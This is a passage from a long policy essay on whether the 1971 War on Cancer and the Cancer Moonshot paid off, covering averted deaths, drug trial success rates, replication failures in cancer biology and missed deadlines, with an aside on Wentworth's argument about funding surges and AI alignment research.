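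Lung cancer accounts for most of the averted deaths. Without it, the total is about 2.5 million, and treatment's share rises from 20% to about 45%. The choice of cancers also lowers treatment's share. According to MLO's *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors*, the five make up nearly half of new diagnoses and deaths, and the team chose them partly because ways to prevent, detect or treat them exist. The study therefore omits childhood leukaemia, Hodgkin's disease, testicular cancer and melanoma, for which new drugs have made the most difference. Counting all cancers would raise treatment's share above 20%, though childhood leukaemia and testicular cancer are too rare to change the total much.

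The study also ends in 2020, soon after treatment began to matter for lung cancer. Goddard and colleagues describe lung cancer treatment before 2014 as largely palliative, relieving symptoms without curing. Since then, deaths from lung cancer have fallen faster than new cases. Among men, deaths fell by 4.7% a year between 2014 and 2023, while new cases fell by about 3% a year. Deaths from melanoma had been level for two decades, then fell by nearly 6% a year between 2013 and 2017, although new cases were still rising. Smoking cannot explain that fall, and doctors had just begun to use checkpoint drugs and other new treatments. Siegel and colleagues cite an estimate that better survival at each stage prevented nearly 174,000 deaths between 2010 and 2019.

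The models also don't show where the knowledge came from. The 80% credited to prevention and screening depended on research too. Epidemiologists had to show that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and doctors had to test whether removing small growths from the bowel prevents cancer.

### What the Act itself caused

Shane Jacobson, chief executive of the American Cancer Society, said in a 2026 press release that federal research funding "has translated to longer lives for people with even the most fatal cancers". This is true of some cancers. But the federal government had been paying for cancer research since 1937, so the National Cancer Act of 1971 should get credit only for what its extra money added.

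The War on Cancer contributed least to the largest cause of the fall in deaths, the decline in smoking. British and American researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the Surgeon General warned the public in 1964. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% that year to 11% in 2023, helped by taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws. The National Cancer Institute also helped, for example by paying for anti-smoking campaigns in 17 states during the 1990s. But the link between smoking and lung cancer had been known for two decades when Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, and the Pap smear, the test behind the fall in cervical cancer deaths, was older still.

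Other countries had no National Cancer Act, so they provide a rough check. *Progress in cancer epidemiology* (La Vecchia, Negri and Carioli, 2021) estimated that falling death rates in what are now the 27 countries of the European Union prevented 4.96 million cancer deaths between 1989 and 2021. This is close to the American total, though the European Union has about a third more people. The causes differed, since stomach cancer accounted for a third of Europe's averted deaths and there was no reduction in lung cancer among women. In Canada, according to *Progress in site-specific cancer mortality in Canada over the last 70 years*, prevention and cheap screening tests had the greatest effect. *Cancer mortality predictions for 2026 in selected Asian countries and Australia* forecasts generally falling rates there, with a drop of about a fifth among South Korean men in a few years.

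These comparisons show that a country could reduce its cancer deaths without an American-style programme, but not what would have happened if no country had had one. French and Korean patients take drugs that American laboratories helped to develop, and Americans take drugs that rely on French and Japanese discoveries. If American research lowered death rates everywhere, comparing countries would not reveal its effect.

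The long delay before discoveries become drugs also makes it hard to judge the programme by death rates. Most of the Act's new money arrived by 1975, but the death rate began to fall only in 1991. That fall came mostly from people stopping smoking and from screening, while many of the drugs that grew out of research on genes and the immune system came after 2000. Critics who judged the programme by deaths in 1986 therefore could not have seen much of its effect, though crediting it with the whole fall since 1991 is a larger mistake.

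### High return or low?

The best evidence for a high return comes from clinical trials. In 2023 Joseph Unger and colleagues examined 162 trials that the National Cancer Institute's network had run since 1980 in which the new treatment did better. They estimated that those treatments had given patients across the country 14.2 million extra years of life by 2020, at a federal cost of $326 per year of life gained.

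That price is too low to take literally. It implies only about $4.6 billion of federal spending, and it leaves out the laboratory research behind the treatments, the drug companies' spending and the cost of treating patients. It also assumes that patients in ordinary hospitals gained as much as those in the trials, and that doctors would not have adopted the treatments without the trials. But even charging the institute's whole budget from 1980 to 2020, roughly $130 billion before adjusting for inflation, to these trials raises the cost to only about $9,000 per year of life. That is still far below the $50,000 to $150,000 that American health economists commonly treat as good value.

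Economists have estimated even larger gains. Darius Lakdawalla and colleagues calculated in 2010 that improvements in survival between 1988 and 2000 had given cancer patients 23 million more years of life, worth about $1.9 trillion. This estimate is weaker than Unger's because it measures survival from diagnosis. Testing for prostate cancer spread rapidly in those years, so some of the added years may reflect earlier diagnosis rather than longer life.

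One argument that cancer research had a low return is that the search for cures contributed almost nothing to averting the 3.45 million lung cancer deaths. Cancer research also compares poorly with heart disease research, which had a smaller budget. The age-adjusted death rate from heart disease fell by about two-thirds between 1970 and 2023, from 493 to 161 per 100,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol work on millions of people with similar problems, and a smoker's risk of a heart attack drops much sooner after quitting than the risk of lung cancer. Still, it fits Bailar's argument that preventing a disease can save more lives than learning to cure it.

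A critic can add that discoveries credited to the war on cancer often began before it, or abroad, and that ordinary growth in grants might have produced many of the rest. This critic could still think cancer research useful and doubt only that the surge added much. Fortune (2004) asked dozens of researchers, doctors and officials why the country was not winning. The great majority were optimistic and believed that the grim statistics did not reflect a wealth of new knowledge. By then the Act was 32 years old, and the death rate was only just falling below its 1971 level.

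Research can deserve a small share of the credit and still be worth its cost, so the two cases are less opposed than they look. The institute now spends a little over $7 billion a year. If a year of life is worth $100,000, its research has to add 70,000 years of life annually to justify that spending, which is the same as postponing 7,000 deaths by ten years each. That is a little over 1% of the deaths from cancer in 2023, and about two-fifths of the 17,000 or so deaths a year that better treatment prevented in the 2010s. The true threshold is higher, because this calculation leaves out the cost of care. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) puts the country's medical spending on cancer at $209 billion in 2020. Even so, research on a disease that kills 600,000 Americans a year can pay for itself with a modest improvement, even if the improvement takes decades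 to arrive.

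## Does a surge of money lower the quality of research?

Cancer research could repay its cost overall even if the sudden increase in funding made much of it worse. James Watson feared that it would, and predicted "well-intentioned mediocrity". In the longer version of his warning, which the mathematician Cook takes from Siddhartha Mukherjee's history of cancer, Watson also told the country to "reject the notion that we will be lucky". He did not explain why mediocre work would harm good work rather than just cost money.

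### The median researcher

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, offered an explanation in July 2023 in the comments under *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a post reporting that funders had more promising applicants than they could fund. When a reader asked about government funding, Wentworth answered that he would rather have no funding than government funding.

Wentworth used the example of a politician who cannot tell good projects from bad and pours money into cancer research, which starts out much like the rest of medical research. He pointed to a chart showing that cancer drugs pass clinical trials less often than other drugs. He thought it plausible that a tenfold cut in cancer funding would bring the pass rate back to normal and leave the benefits to patients about the same.

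Weak projects cause harm as well as waste, through what Wentworth calls the "median researcher" problem. Ideas spread through a field when ordinary researchers find them convincing, so the typical researcher's judgement matters more than the best researchers'. In psychology, he said, the best researchers knew enough statistics to recognise bad studies but typical researchers did not, and some studies became famous before anyone found that they did not replicate. When weak projects fill a field, the people who run them train the newcomers and advise the funders, and they have a reason to defend standards that their own work can meet.

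Good work may continue in such a field, but outsiders can no longer find it. Wentworth illustrated this with a story about a farmer who forces a leprechaun to show him the tree where the leprechaun's gold is buried, ties a ribbon round it and goes to fetch a shovel. When the farmer comes back, there is a ribbon on every tree.

Wentworth expected that $100 billion for alignment would create a field where more than 90% of projects were useless. He was confident that the benefit would be at least ten times smaller than the budget suggested, but much less sure that the money would do net harm. His firmer reason for expecting harm was that some of the money would speed up AI development.

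Several readers disagreed. One said that 300 perfectly coordinated people would achieve far less against cancer than today's inefficient system does. Another thought private funders had the same weakness, because most grantmakers in AI safety also judge applicants by superficial signs, while universities support plenty of specialised work that politicians don't understand. A third pointed to machine learning, which makes good progress despite being huge and, the reader believed, largely publicly funded. Experiments there give quick answers, and the leading conferences reject about three-quarters of submissions.

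One critic objected that France has won 13 Fields medals, against 15 for the much larger United States, and credited its many secure, publicly funded posts. Someone replied that mathematicians can check a proof, but a valid proof in an alignment paper may have nothing to do with real AI systems. Wentworth made a similar point about experiments. He argued that the problems that give quick feedback are the ones people would solve anyway, and that a field focused on them will neglect the most dangerous ones.

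The critic also asked whether Wentworth had any evidence beyond the leprechaun. Cancer research provides some, because many people have measured how often its drugs work and how often its experiments replicate.

### Why cancer drugs fail more often

Cancer drugs fail more often than others. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, followed more than 21,000 compounds through trials between 2000 and 2015. They calculated the share of drug-disease pairings that went from a first trial in people to approval. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, made a similar calculation for the data company Citeline, covering 2014 to 2023.

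| Field | All programmes, 2000–2015 | Each drug's main disease only, 2000–2015 | All programmes, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 3.4% | 11.4% | 4.7% |
| Autoimmune disease | 15.1% | 20.3% | 9.3% |
| Infectious disease | 25.2% | 26.7% | 8.4% |
| Heart and circulation | 25.5% | 26.6% | 6.0% |
| All diseases | 13.8% | 21.6% | 6.7% |

The last column is not comparable with the others. Chancellor multiplied the pass rates of the separate stages, while Wong and colleagues followed each programme from start to finish and assumed that a drug had passed any stage missing from the records. When Wong and colleagues multiplied the pass rates instead, their figure for all diseases fell from 13.8% to 6.9%.

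In the 2000–2015 data, the success rate for cancer drugs is about a sixth of the 20.9% for all other diseases combined. Much of that gap arises because companies tested the same cancer drug against many kinds of tumour. They ran about 5.6 cancer programmes for every one aimed at a drug's main disease, compared with 1.8 in other fields. Counting only main diseases, cancer drugs succeeded about half as often as the rest. To close the remaining gap without losing any approved drug, companies would have had to drop just over half of their main cancer programmes, rather than nine-tenths, and know in advance which ones would fail.

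A more basic problem with using these figures against public funding is that they describe programmes that companies sponsored. Even if cancer drugs fail too often, the people who chose them were mostly specialists spending their employers' money, not politicians.

Heavy funding and failure do not always go together. Infectious disease has had the NIH's second-largest institute for most of this century, and its drugs did better than average in both sets of figures. Respiratory drugs had no campaign comparable to cancer's, yet they succeeded only 4.5% of the time in Chancellor's data, slightly less often than cancer drugs.

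One rival explanation is that cancer is biologically harder. Tumours differ from patient to patient, and doctors often cannot tell who will respond to a drug. Wong and colleagues found that cancer programmes succeeded 10.7% of the time when companies used a biological marker, such as HER2, to choose patients, and 1.6% of the time when they did not. Companies may have had markers mainly for their better drugs, so the markers probably do not account for the whole difference. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that many cancer drugs fail because nobody knows which patients to give them to.

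High prices are another explanation for the low success rate of cancer drugs. Suppose it costs $60 million to test a drug. If an approved drug earns $400 million, a company needs about 15 successes in 100 to break even. If it earns $2 billion, 3 in 100 are enough. New cancer drugs often cost American patients and their insurers more than $200,000 a year, so companies can afford to test drugs that they would abandon in a field with lower prices. A low success rate can therefore result from high prices and need not reflect poor science.

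Looser approval rules may also affect the pass rate. Regulators often approve cancer drugs because tumours shrink or take longer to grow, without waiting for evidence that patients live longer. Fawcett notes in *Why So Many Promising New Cancer Drugs Fail in Clinical Trials* that many trials measure the time before the disease gets worse. An easier test should raise any given drug's chance of passing, but it also encourages companies to enter weaker drugs, so the overall pass rate could rise or fall.

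By Constantin's figures, the average cost of developing a drug rose from $100 million in 1975 to $1.3 billion in 2005. She blames regulation for confining cancer research to large companies and familiar types of drug despite the extra money. But regulation doesn't explain well why cancer research does worse than other fields, since the same agency regulates them all.

Some of the evidence supports Wentworth. Researchers completed 1,421 cancer trials in 2025, about twice as many as in the next-largest field, according to Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026). Chancellor says that many cancer drugs closely follow a rival's, and that companies drop them when they see no market. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* attributes the crowding partly to "dramatic increases in funding". Crowding is a real harm of too much money, though a drug that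 counts as a failure here because it works no better than its rival isn't bad science. Most failures are of a different kind. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, reviewed six decades of studies and attributed 77% of failures in all fields to biological reasons, such as a drug being unsafe or not working. Several of them belong to groups that oppose animal testing, so they had an interest in that result. They also found that between 80% and 91% of drugs had failed in every period since the 1960s, so high failure rates began before the war on cancer.

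### Repeating the experiments

Laboratory research is a better test of Wentworth's argument, because public grants pay for much of it and no regulator checks the results. In 2012 Glenn Begley, a former head of cancer research at the drug company Amgen, and the surgeon Lee Ellis reported that Amgen's scientists had tried to confirm 53 landmark findings and succeeded with six. In the most prestigious journals, the findings that failed had about as many citations on average as those that held up. Some of the failed findings had led to hundreds of further papers that built on the claim without testing it. Bayer had reported a success rate of about 25% the year before.

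Neither company released enough detail for others to check its work. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, therefore ran a public test, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. They planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published from 2010 to 2012, and other scientists reviewed each plan before the work began. They finished only 50 experiments, from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the data needed to calculate the size of an effect were publicly available for just four of the 193.

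The 50 experiments covered 158 effects. Where the original scientists had given a numerical result for a positive effect, 43% of the repeats found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The team calculated that about 87% should have done so if the original results were accurate. The median gap between treated and untreated groups was also 85% smaller in the repeats. It fell from 2.96 times the normal variation within a group, where the groups hardly overlap, to 0.43 times, which is easy to miss.

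These results do not show that most of the original claims were false. About four-fifths of the positive effects were in the same direction when the experiments were repeated, compared with the half expected by chance, and effects that were larger in the original experiments tended to be larger in the repeats. A repeat can also fail because the original paper left out a necessary step. But laboratories that exaggerate effects this much will send many weak drugs into trials.

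Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, argue that this may be tolerable up to a point. They compare laboratory research to a diagnostic test that picks out ideas worth trying in patients. The test approves many bad ideas, but nobody knows how often it rejects good ones, and a stricter test might reject more of them. Their point is sound, but it does not excuse the most basic omissions. The original scientists reported assigning animals at random for only one of the 15 animal experiments, and they reported concealing which animals were treated from the people measuring the results for none. Both precautions are easy to take. A field whose typical member skips them, and whose journals publish the results anyway, is a fair example of the median researcher problem.

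It is less clear that money caused the problem. Psychologists have far smaller budgets and do better. Errington and colleagues cite 307 careful replications of psychology experiments, of which 64% succeeded, with effects 68% as large as the originals. In *Cancer Research Is Broken*, the statistician Gelman suggests that larger sums give biomedical scientists more reason to cut corners, though he told a reader that he had no specific source in mind. One commenter who had worked in laboratories recalled that cancer groups had much more money than other biomedical groups and needed striking results to keep their funding. Another replied that drug companies lose money when they chase false leads, which is why a company exposed the problem.

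The best comparison is with medical fields that have had far less money than cancer research, and their work looks no better. A research institute for ALS, the fatal nerve disease, tested more than 100 potential drugs in mice, in a model where earlier studies had found drugs effective, and none worked. Eight of the compounds had already failed in trials involving thousands of patients. In a programme to repeat studies of spinal cord injury, two of twelve findings held up clearly, one of them much more weakly than before. Like cancer research, both fields rely on small animal experiments that other scientists seldom repeat.

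### What the extra dollar buys

If funders know which proposals are best, they pay for those first, so each increase in the budget buys weaker work than the last. In *Big names or big ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared reviewers' scores for more than 130,000 NIH grants with what the scientists later produced. A score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. Casadevall and Fang, working with Anthony Bowen, reanalyzed the best-scoring fifth and found that reviewers could hardly predict which of those grants would do well. Neither result suggests that quality collapses just below the cut-off. When the cancer institute began funding a much larger share of applications in the 1970s, the average grant probably became somewhat weaker, but the additional grants were far from worthless.

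Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, measured the value of extra money more directly by using a quirk in how the NIH ranks proposals. Each review committee scores its own applications, and an institute then compares them by their rank within their committees. A proposal can therefore win because it faced weak competition, so some research areas get more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million for an area led to about 2.3 more patents by private companies, and about half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. Academics cannot easily inflate this count, because companies pay for their own patents. But these increases were small, so the study doesn't show what a sudden fivefold increase would do.

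Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) got less encouraging results for individual scientists. They compared applicants who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed, and found that a grant of about $1.7 million produced only one additional paper over five years, an increase of 7%. Many of those who missed had found money elsewhere. One more grant may therefore do little in a well-funded field, where good scientists have other sources, but it could matter more in a poorly funded one.

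Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) examines whether money can draw existing scientists into a new subject. Myers studied how scientists responded when the NIH invited proposals on topics it had chosen, and found that they needed a substantial amount of expected funding to move even slightly away from their usual work. This supports Wentworth's argument, since a funder who wants quick growth will find it expensive to recruit experts and may have to rely on beginners. But Myers also found that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants were more productive, perhaps by enough to cover the extra cost.

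There is also some evidence for Wentworth's claim that good new work is harder to notice in a crowded field, whatever made the field grow. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) analysed 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As a field published more papers each year, citations became more concentrated on papers that were already famous, and new papers were less likely to become famous. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers fall back on familiar work. Citations measure attention rather than truth, so the study cannot show that the neglected papers were better.

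### After the NIH budget doubled

The clearest modern example of a surge is the doubling of the NIH's budget, which funds research across American medicine. Congress raised it from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, then held it nearly level. Over the next decade, inflation reduced its value by about a fifth.

Universities had responded to the growth in funding by building laboratories and taking on more students and junior researchers, who are often paid from grants to do most of the experiments. Someone who began a doctorate in 2000 was not ready to run a laboratory until the growth had stopped. As a result, scientists had to compete harder for grants. Applications to the NIH nearly doubled between 1998 and 2006, and the share that won funding fell from about 32% around 2000 to 20% in 2006.

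In *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (2014), Bruce Alberts, Marc Kirschner, Shirley Tilghman and Harold Varmus wrote that the resulting competition favoured safe projects over original ones and pushed scientists to rush into print, cut corners and exaggerate. They relied more on long experience than on measurements; Varmus had led the NIH when the doubling began. Their account fits the replication results, since the papers that Errington's team tested came out between 2010 and 2012, when competition was intense. Nobody has run a comparable test on papers from before the doubling, so it is impossible to say whether quality fell.

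Watson and Wentworth expected plentiful money to let weak work through, whereas Alberts and his colleagues blamed the scarcity that followed a period of plenty. The war on cancer's budget had also gone from plenty to scarcity in the 1970s. A slower increase that Congress could have sustained might have avoided much of the trouble at the same total cost.

### The check that clinical trials provide

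Wentworth conceded that cancer research had made steady progress "despite the mess", because clinical trials show whether a treatment works. Researchers can try many bad ideas if trials reliably pick out the good ones. The check can be slow, as it was with high-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer.

The check works best when trials measure survival. In 2015 Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad examined 54 American approvals of cancer drugs between 2008 and 2012. Regulators had based 36 of them on substitute measures such as tumour shrinkage. Several years later, the drug had proved to lengthen life in five of those 36 cases and failed to in 18, and its effect on survival was still unknown in the other 13. The field had a good measure of success and partly stopped using it, with regulators' approval and to companies' benefit. This is close to Wentworth's prediction about what happens to standards, though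 the pressure came at least as much from desperate patients and high prices as from research grants.

*Treatment Success in Cancer* summarises earlier studies which found that 25% to 50% of the new treatments tested in publicly sponsored randomised trials were successful. That is about what one would hope for, since doctors should randomly assign patients only when they do not know which treatment is better. If mediocre ideas had taken over publicly funded cancer research, we would expect many more of these trials to have failed.

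Watson and Wentworth were therefore right that extra money funds weaker work on average, and that unreliable findings can spread through a large field as easily as sound ones. The evidence does not support Wentworth's guess that cancer research could lose nine-tenths of its funding with little harm, and it does not show that the money caused the unreliable findings. Such findings are common wherever scientists rarely check one another's work, including in fields with little money. Wentworth's argument is therefore weaker for cancer but more worrying for alignment, which has no equivalent of a survival trial to test its findings.

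## What did the Cancer Moonshot add, and what became of the deadlines?

In 2016 Congress gave cancer research another burst of funding, this time for a goal with a deadline. The Moonshot's backers aimed to make ten years of progress against cancer in five. Nobody defined a year's worth of progress, so there was no way to judge afterwards whether the programme had succeeded.

### Ten recommendations and $1.8 billion

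The National Cancer Institute needed projects to match the slogan, so it relied on a Blue Ribbon Panel of 28 researchers, doctors, patient advocates and people from companies and government. Seven working groups went through more than 1,600 suggestions from scientists and the public. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Moonshot Blue Ribbon Panel Report 2016* (2016), the panel settled on ten recommendations:

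- a network through which patients could have their tumours analysed, share the results and register in advance for trials
- a network of laboratories studying why immunotherapy works on some tumours and fails on others
- research on how tumours become resistant to drugs
- linked databases that researchers, doctors and patients could all use
- research on fusion proteins, which form when two genes join and which drive many childhood cancers
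- better ways to track and relieve patients' symptoms
- wider use of proven prevention and screening, such as papillomavirus vaccination and tobacco control
- analysis of stored tumour samples from thousands of patients, to learn which features predict that a standard treatment will work
- three-dimensional atlases of how tumours grow from early lesions to advanced cancer
- new technology, such as implanted devices that test tiny doses of drugs inside a tumour

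Most of this list would have made little sense in 1971, when scientists had not yet identified any human cancer genes. By 2016 they had sequenced the human genome, found hundreds of genes that help cause cancer, and developed drugs that act on some of them. The panel could therefore ask narrow questions. For example, imatinib blocks a fusion protein, so it was reasonable to look for drugs against the fusion proteins in childhood cancers.

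The Moonshot had better prospects than the War on Cancer by Casadevall and Fang's rule that large programmes succeed once the science is ready for engineering. But the panel also wanted to know how tumours develop and why drugs stop working, which are gaps in basic understanding. Its leaders called the moment a "once-in-a-lifetime opportunity". The Senate's consultants had made a similar claim in 1970, and Rettig's objection to it applies here too, since scientists could say the same in almost any year. Memorial Sloan Kettering recalls that many scientists felt a twinge of déjà vu, and that some were hesitant, though grateful for the money.

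The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 funded the Moonshot. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Moonshot*, funding was $300 million in both 2017 and 2018 and $400 million in 2019, then fell to about $195 million a year from 2020 to 2022 and was $216 million in 2023. The 2023 amount was about 3% of the institute's budget. By contrast, Congress raised the institute's whole budget by 62% in fiscal 1972.

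Aberlin counts more than 240 research projects and 70 programmes funded with this money. They include the Human Tumor Atlas Network, which publishes three-dimensional models of tumours for anyone to use, and platforms that combine data from many studies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cancer Moonshot* (2023) reports thousands of scientific papers, 49 clinical trials and more than 30 patent filings in the first four years.

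These figures measure activity and don't show whether patients benefited. *The Cancer Moonshot* (2021), the National Cancer Institute's progress report on its own programme, described the Moonshot as "well on its way to producing meaningful improvements". The Congressional Research Service, which does not run the programme, wrote in 2023 that the full effect on patients' health remained unknown. The cancer death rate fell by about 1.4% a year between 2016 and 2023, no faster than before, but this doesn't settle the question, because hardly any treatment that began with Moonshot money could have reached many patients by then.

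### Halving the death rate in 25 years

In February 2022 Biden, by then president, relaunched the Moonshot with the measurable goal of cutting the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half over 25 years (White House, *President Biden Reignites Cancer Moonshot to End Cancer as We Know It*, 2022).

Halving the cancer death rate in 25 years requires it to fall by about 2.7% every year until 2047. If the rate falls by a fraction *r* each year, after 25 years it is (1 − *r*)²⁵ of its starting level, and setting that equal to one half gives an *r* of about 0.027. A fall of 2% a year would cut the rate by only about 40%, because each year's fall applies to a rate that is already lower.

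| Yearly fall | Where the figure comes from | Years needed to halve the rate | Total fall after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Trend for both sexes, 2001–2023 | 46 | 31% |
| 1.7% | Men only, 2018–2022 | 40 | 35% |
| 2.3% | Recent trend as researchers saw it in 2023 | 30 | 44% |
| 2.7% | Needed to meet the goal | 25 | 50% |

When the NIH announced a study of the goal in 2023, the researchers thought the cancer death rate was falling by 2.3% a year, which would have left the country only a little short of the target. Later figures show a slower decline. According to the American Hospital Association's *Report finds steady decline in cancer death rates*, the rate fell by an average of 1.7% a year for men and 1.3% for women between 2018 and 2022. Siegel and colleagues find that it fell by 1.5% a year from 2001 to 2023, with no lasting acceleration. The rate was 143.6 per 100,000 in 2022,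 so the target, half that, is about 72. If the rate kept falling by 1.5% a year, it would be about 98 in 2047.

To meet the goal, the country would have to nearly double the pace of the past two decades and sustain it for a generation. Reducing smoking would not be enough. Siegel and colleagues attribute about 183,000 of the 626,000 cancer deaths they expect in 2026 to smoking, so preventing all of those would lower the death rate by less than 30%. Progress against some other cancers has slowed. Deaths from prostate cancer fell by 3.5% a year between 1993 and 2012 but have since fallen by only 0.6% a year, and deaths from cancer of the womb lining are rising.

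Barron Lerner, a professor of medicine at New York University, called the goal "extremely unlikely" in PBS's *Biden to commit to new moonshot goal of halving cancer death rate*. The goal could still be met if a new class of drugs or a good screening test changed the trend, as checkpoint drugs did for melanoma, but that depends on discoveries nobody can schedule.

### After the money ran out

The relaunched Moonshot was broader than the original, covering screening, prevention and access to care. The administration gave much of the new research to ARPA-H, an agency Congress had first funded in 2022 to back risky medical technology. ARPA-H committed $240 million to cancer. The Congressional Research Service could not tell how many of the other announcements were new and how many described work that agencies were already doing.

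Biden asked Congress to renew the original fund and provide $2.9 billion for 2025 and 2026. By September 2023, when the fund was about to expire, no member had introduced a bill to do so. The National Cancer Institute's *NCI FY 2024 Appropriation Brings Clarity and Difficult Choices* reports that the institute lost $216 million of Moonshot money as a result and gained $120 million in its ordinary budget. This left it with $7.22 billion, $96 million less than the year before. It also had $117 million of unspent Moonshot money to use in 2024.

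Much larger threats followed under President Trump. In 2025 his administration froze grants to Columbia and Harvard in a dispute over campus protests, and the freeze reached scientists whose awards the Moonshot had once supported, according to CBS News' *Biden's "Cancer Moonshot" hit by Trump's cuts to research*. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Cancer Policy Monitor* (2025) reported that the administration also proposed cutting the NIH budget from $47 billion to about $27 billion. A study described in Cancer Health counted 181 National Cancer Institute grants ended since early 2025, with about $317 million unspent. Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee said the institute fired more than 200 staff in 2025.

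Congress rejected the proposed cut to the cancer institute's budget. It gave the institute $7.352 billion for 2026, an increase of $128 million, according to *The end of "more money, more people, more trials"* (2026), a sponsored article in The Cancer Letter. That is slightly more than the institute received in 2023, but less after inflation.

Scientists still found grants much harder to win. In January 2026 an ordinary proposal to the institute had to rank in reviewers' top 4% to be funded. The Cancer Letter's *The Directors* (2026) reports that cancer centres were paying investigators $50,000 to $100,000 at a time from their own funds to keep laboratories open. In October the institute's director, Anthony Letai, said it had paid out all its grant money for the year, according to The Cancer Letter's *Letai announces* (2026). The next budget is unsettled, and the stopgap funding law expires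 on 11 December 2026.

### Who promised what, and by when

The 2047 target is the latest in a series of deadlines. The table adds the American plan for Alzheimer's disease, which also set a deadline before anyone understood the disease well.

| Goal | Who set it | What had happened by the date |
|---|---|---|
| Conquer cancer by 1976 | Mary Lasker's allies, 1969 | Doctors could cure many children with leukaemia and many people with Hodgkin's disease, but the overall death rate was rising |
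| Cut cancer deaths by a third by 1980 | Frank Rauscher of the National Cancer Institute, 1971 | The death rate was about 4% higher than in 1971 |
| Halve the cancer death rate by 2000 | President Reagan and the National Cancer Institute, 1980s | The rate was a few per cent lower than in 1980 |
| End suffering and death from cancer by 2015 | Andrew von Eschenbach, the institute's director, 2003 | The rate had fallen by about a sixth, and nearly 600,000 Americans a year still died |
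| Prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease by 2025 | The US health department, 2012 | Two drugs on the market slowed the disease modestly, and nobody had a proven way to prevent it |

President Nixon's main statements on cancer do not support the claim in History News Network's *The "War on Cancer" at 50* that he promised a cure by the bicentennial in 1976. In his May 1971 *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, he warned of a wait "of unknown and possibly anguishing duration". When he signed the National Cancer Act that December, he spoke of a national commitment "to attempt to find a cure", according to the transcript in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Nixon signing NCA*.

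The 1976 date came from Lasker's side. *Mr. Nixon* (1969), the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer's *Washington Post* advertisement that quoted Farber, asked, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?" A campaign memo, *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer*, called for a "National Goal by 1976". Both documents proposed an attempt, but the advertisement also assured readers that top researchers had no doubt a final answer could be found, so the public could reasonably have taken it as a promise.

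The Alzheimer's plan came closest to its goal but still fell well short. Lecanemab, which regulators fully approved in 2023, clears the protein amyloid from the brain. In a trial of about 1,800 people with early disease, those who took it declined 27% less over 18 months than those on a placebo. The difference was less than half a point on an 18-point scale, which many patients and families would not notice. The plan deserves little of the credit, because the drug grew out of Swedish research on a rare inherited mutation described in 2001.

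### What the deadlines did

Deadlines influenced the choice of projects less than one might expect. The clearest case is the Blue Ribbon Panel, which recommended tumour atlases and shared databases even though these are slow to benefit patients. The panel wrote that it had favoured work "that could be most rapidly applied to patient care", and its working groups had to say where each field should be in one to five years. In the 1970s the institute spent about half its money on basic research, despite campaigners' talk of a cure by 1976. Haste did more damage in the cancer control programme, which ran mass breast X-ray screening.

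Some critics think the promise of a cure did harm by drawing attention away from prevention. VQR's *Profits and False Promises*, by a breast cancer survivor, argues that research funding let politicians look tough on cancer without regulating industrial chemicals. Reagan, for example, praised cancer research in 1988 after loosening controls on pollution. The essay relies partly on a 1978 federal report, which warned that asbestos and other workplace carcinogens might come to account for as much as 40% of cancer deaths. That figure was far too high. In 1981 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto put the workplace share at about 4%. The writer may be right about the politicians' motives, but stricter rules on chemicals would have prevented far fewer deaths than the essay implies.

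The damage to credibility fell mostly on individuals. Von Eschenbach's 2015 goal hurt his standing with the many scientists who thought it impossible. In 2021 he told The ASCO Post, in *The National Cancer Act of 1971*, that "cure" had been "a political word" that people should stop using about cancer. He still thought it rational to say that cancer could be eliminated as a threat to life, but he gave no date.

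Congress does not seem to have punished the field for missing deadlines. The cancer institute's budget kept rising for several years after the 1976 deadline. Congress was doubling the NIH's budget when the 2000 deadline passed, and it created the Moonshot fund a year after the 2015 deadline. None of the officials who set these deadlines still held the same post when they arrived, which may be one reason missing them had so few consequences. OpenAI's four-year alignment programme, announced in 2023, ended before its deadline.

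Lerner doubted the 2047 target but accepted that "hyperbolic goals" can be necessary to get the public's attention. The best evidence for this comes from Alzheimer's disease. After the plan set a 2025 deadline, Congress told the NIH to estimate each year what meeting it would cost, which gave advocates a specific sum to ask for. Federal spending on research into Alzheimer's and related dementias rose from roughly $500 million in 2012 to more than $3.5 billion in 2023. An ageing electorate and a strong lobby would probably have won some of that increase anyway. Most of the increase came after 2015, too late for new laboratory work to lead to an approved drug by 2025. In 2024 Congress extended the law behind the plan to 2035.

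A deadline can also make the money temporary. The National Cancer Act raised the cancer institute's ordinary budget, and most of the increase remained after hopes of a cure by 1976 had faded. The Moonshot had a separate fund with an end date, and when the fund expired, the institute had to find room for the projects in a smaller budget.

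## What has the BRAIN Initiative bought by paying for tools first?

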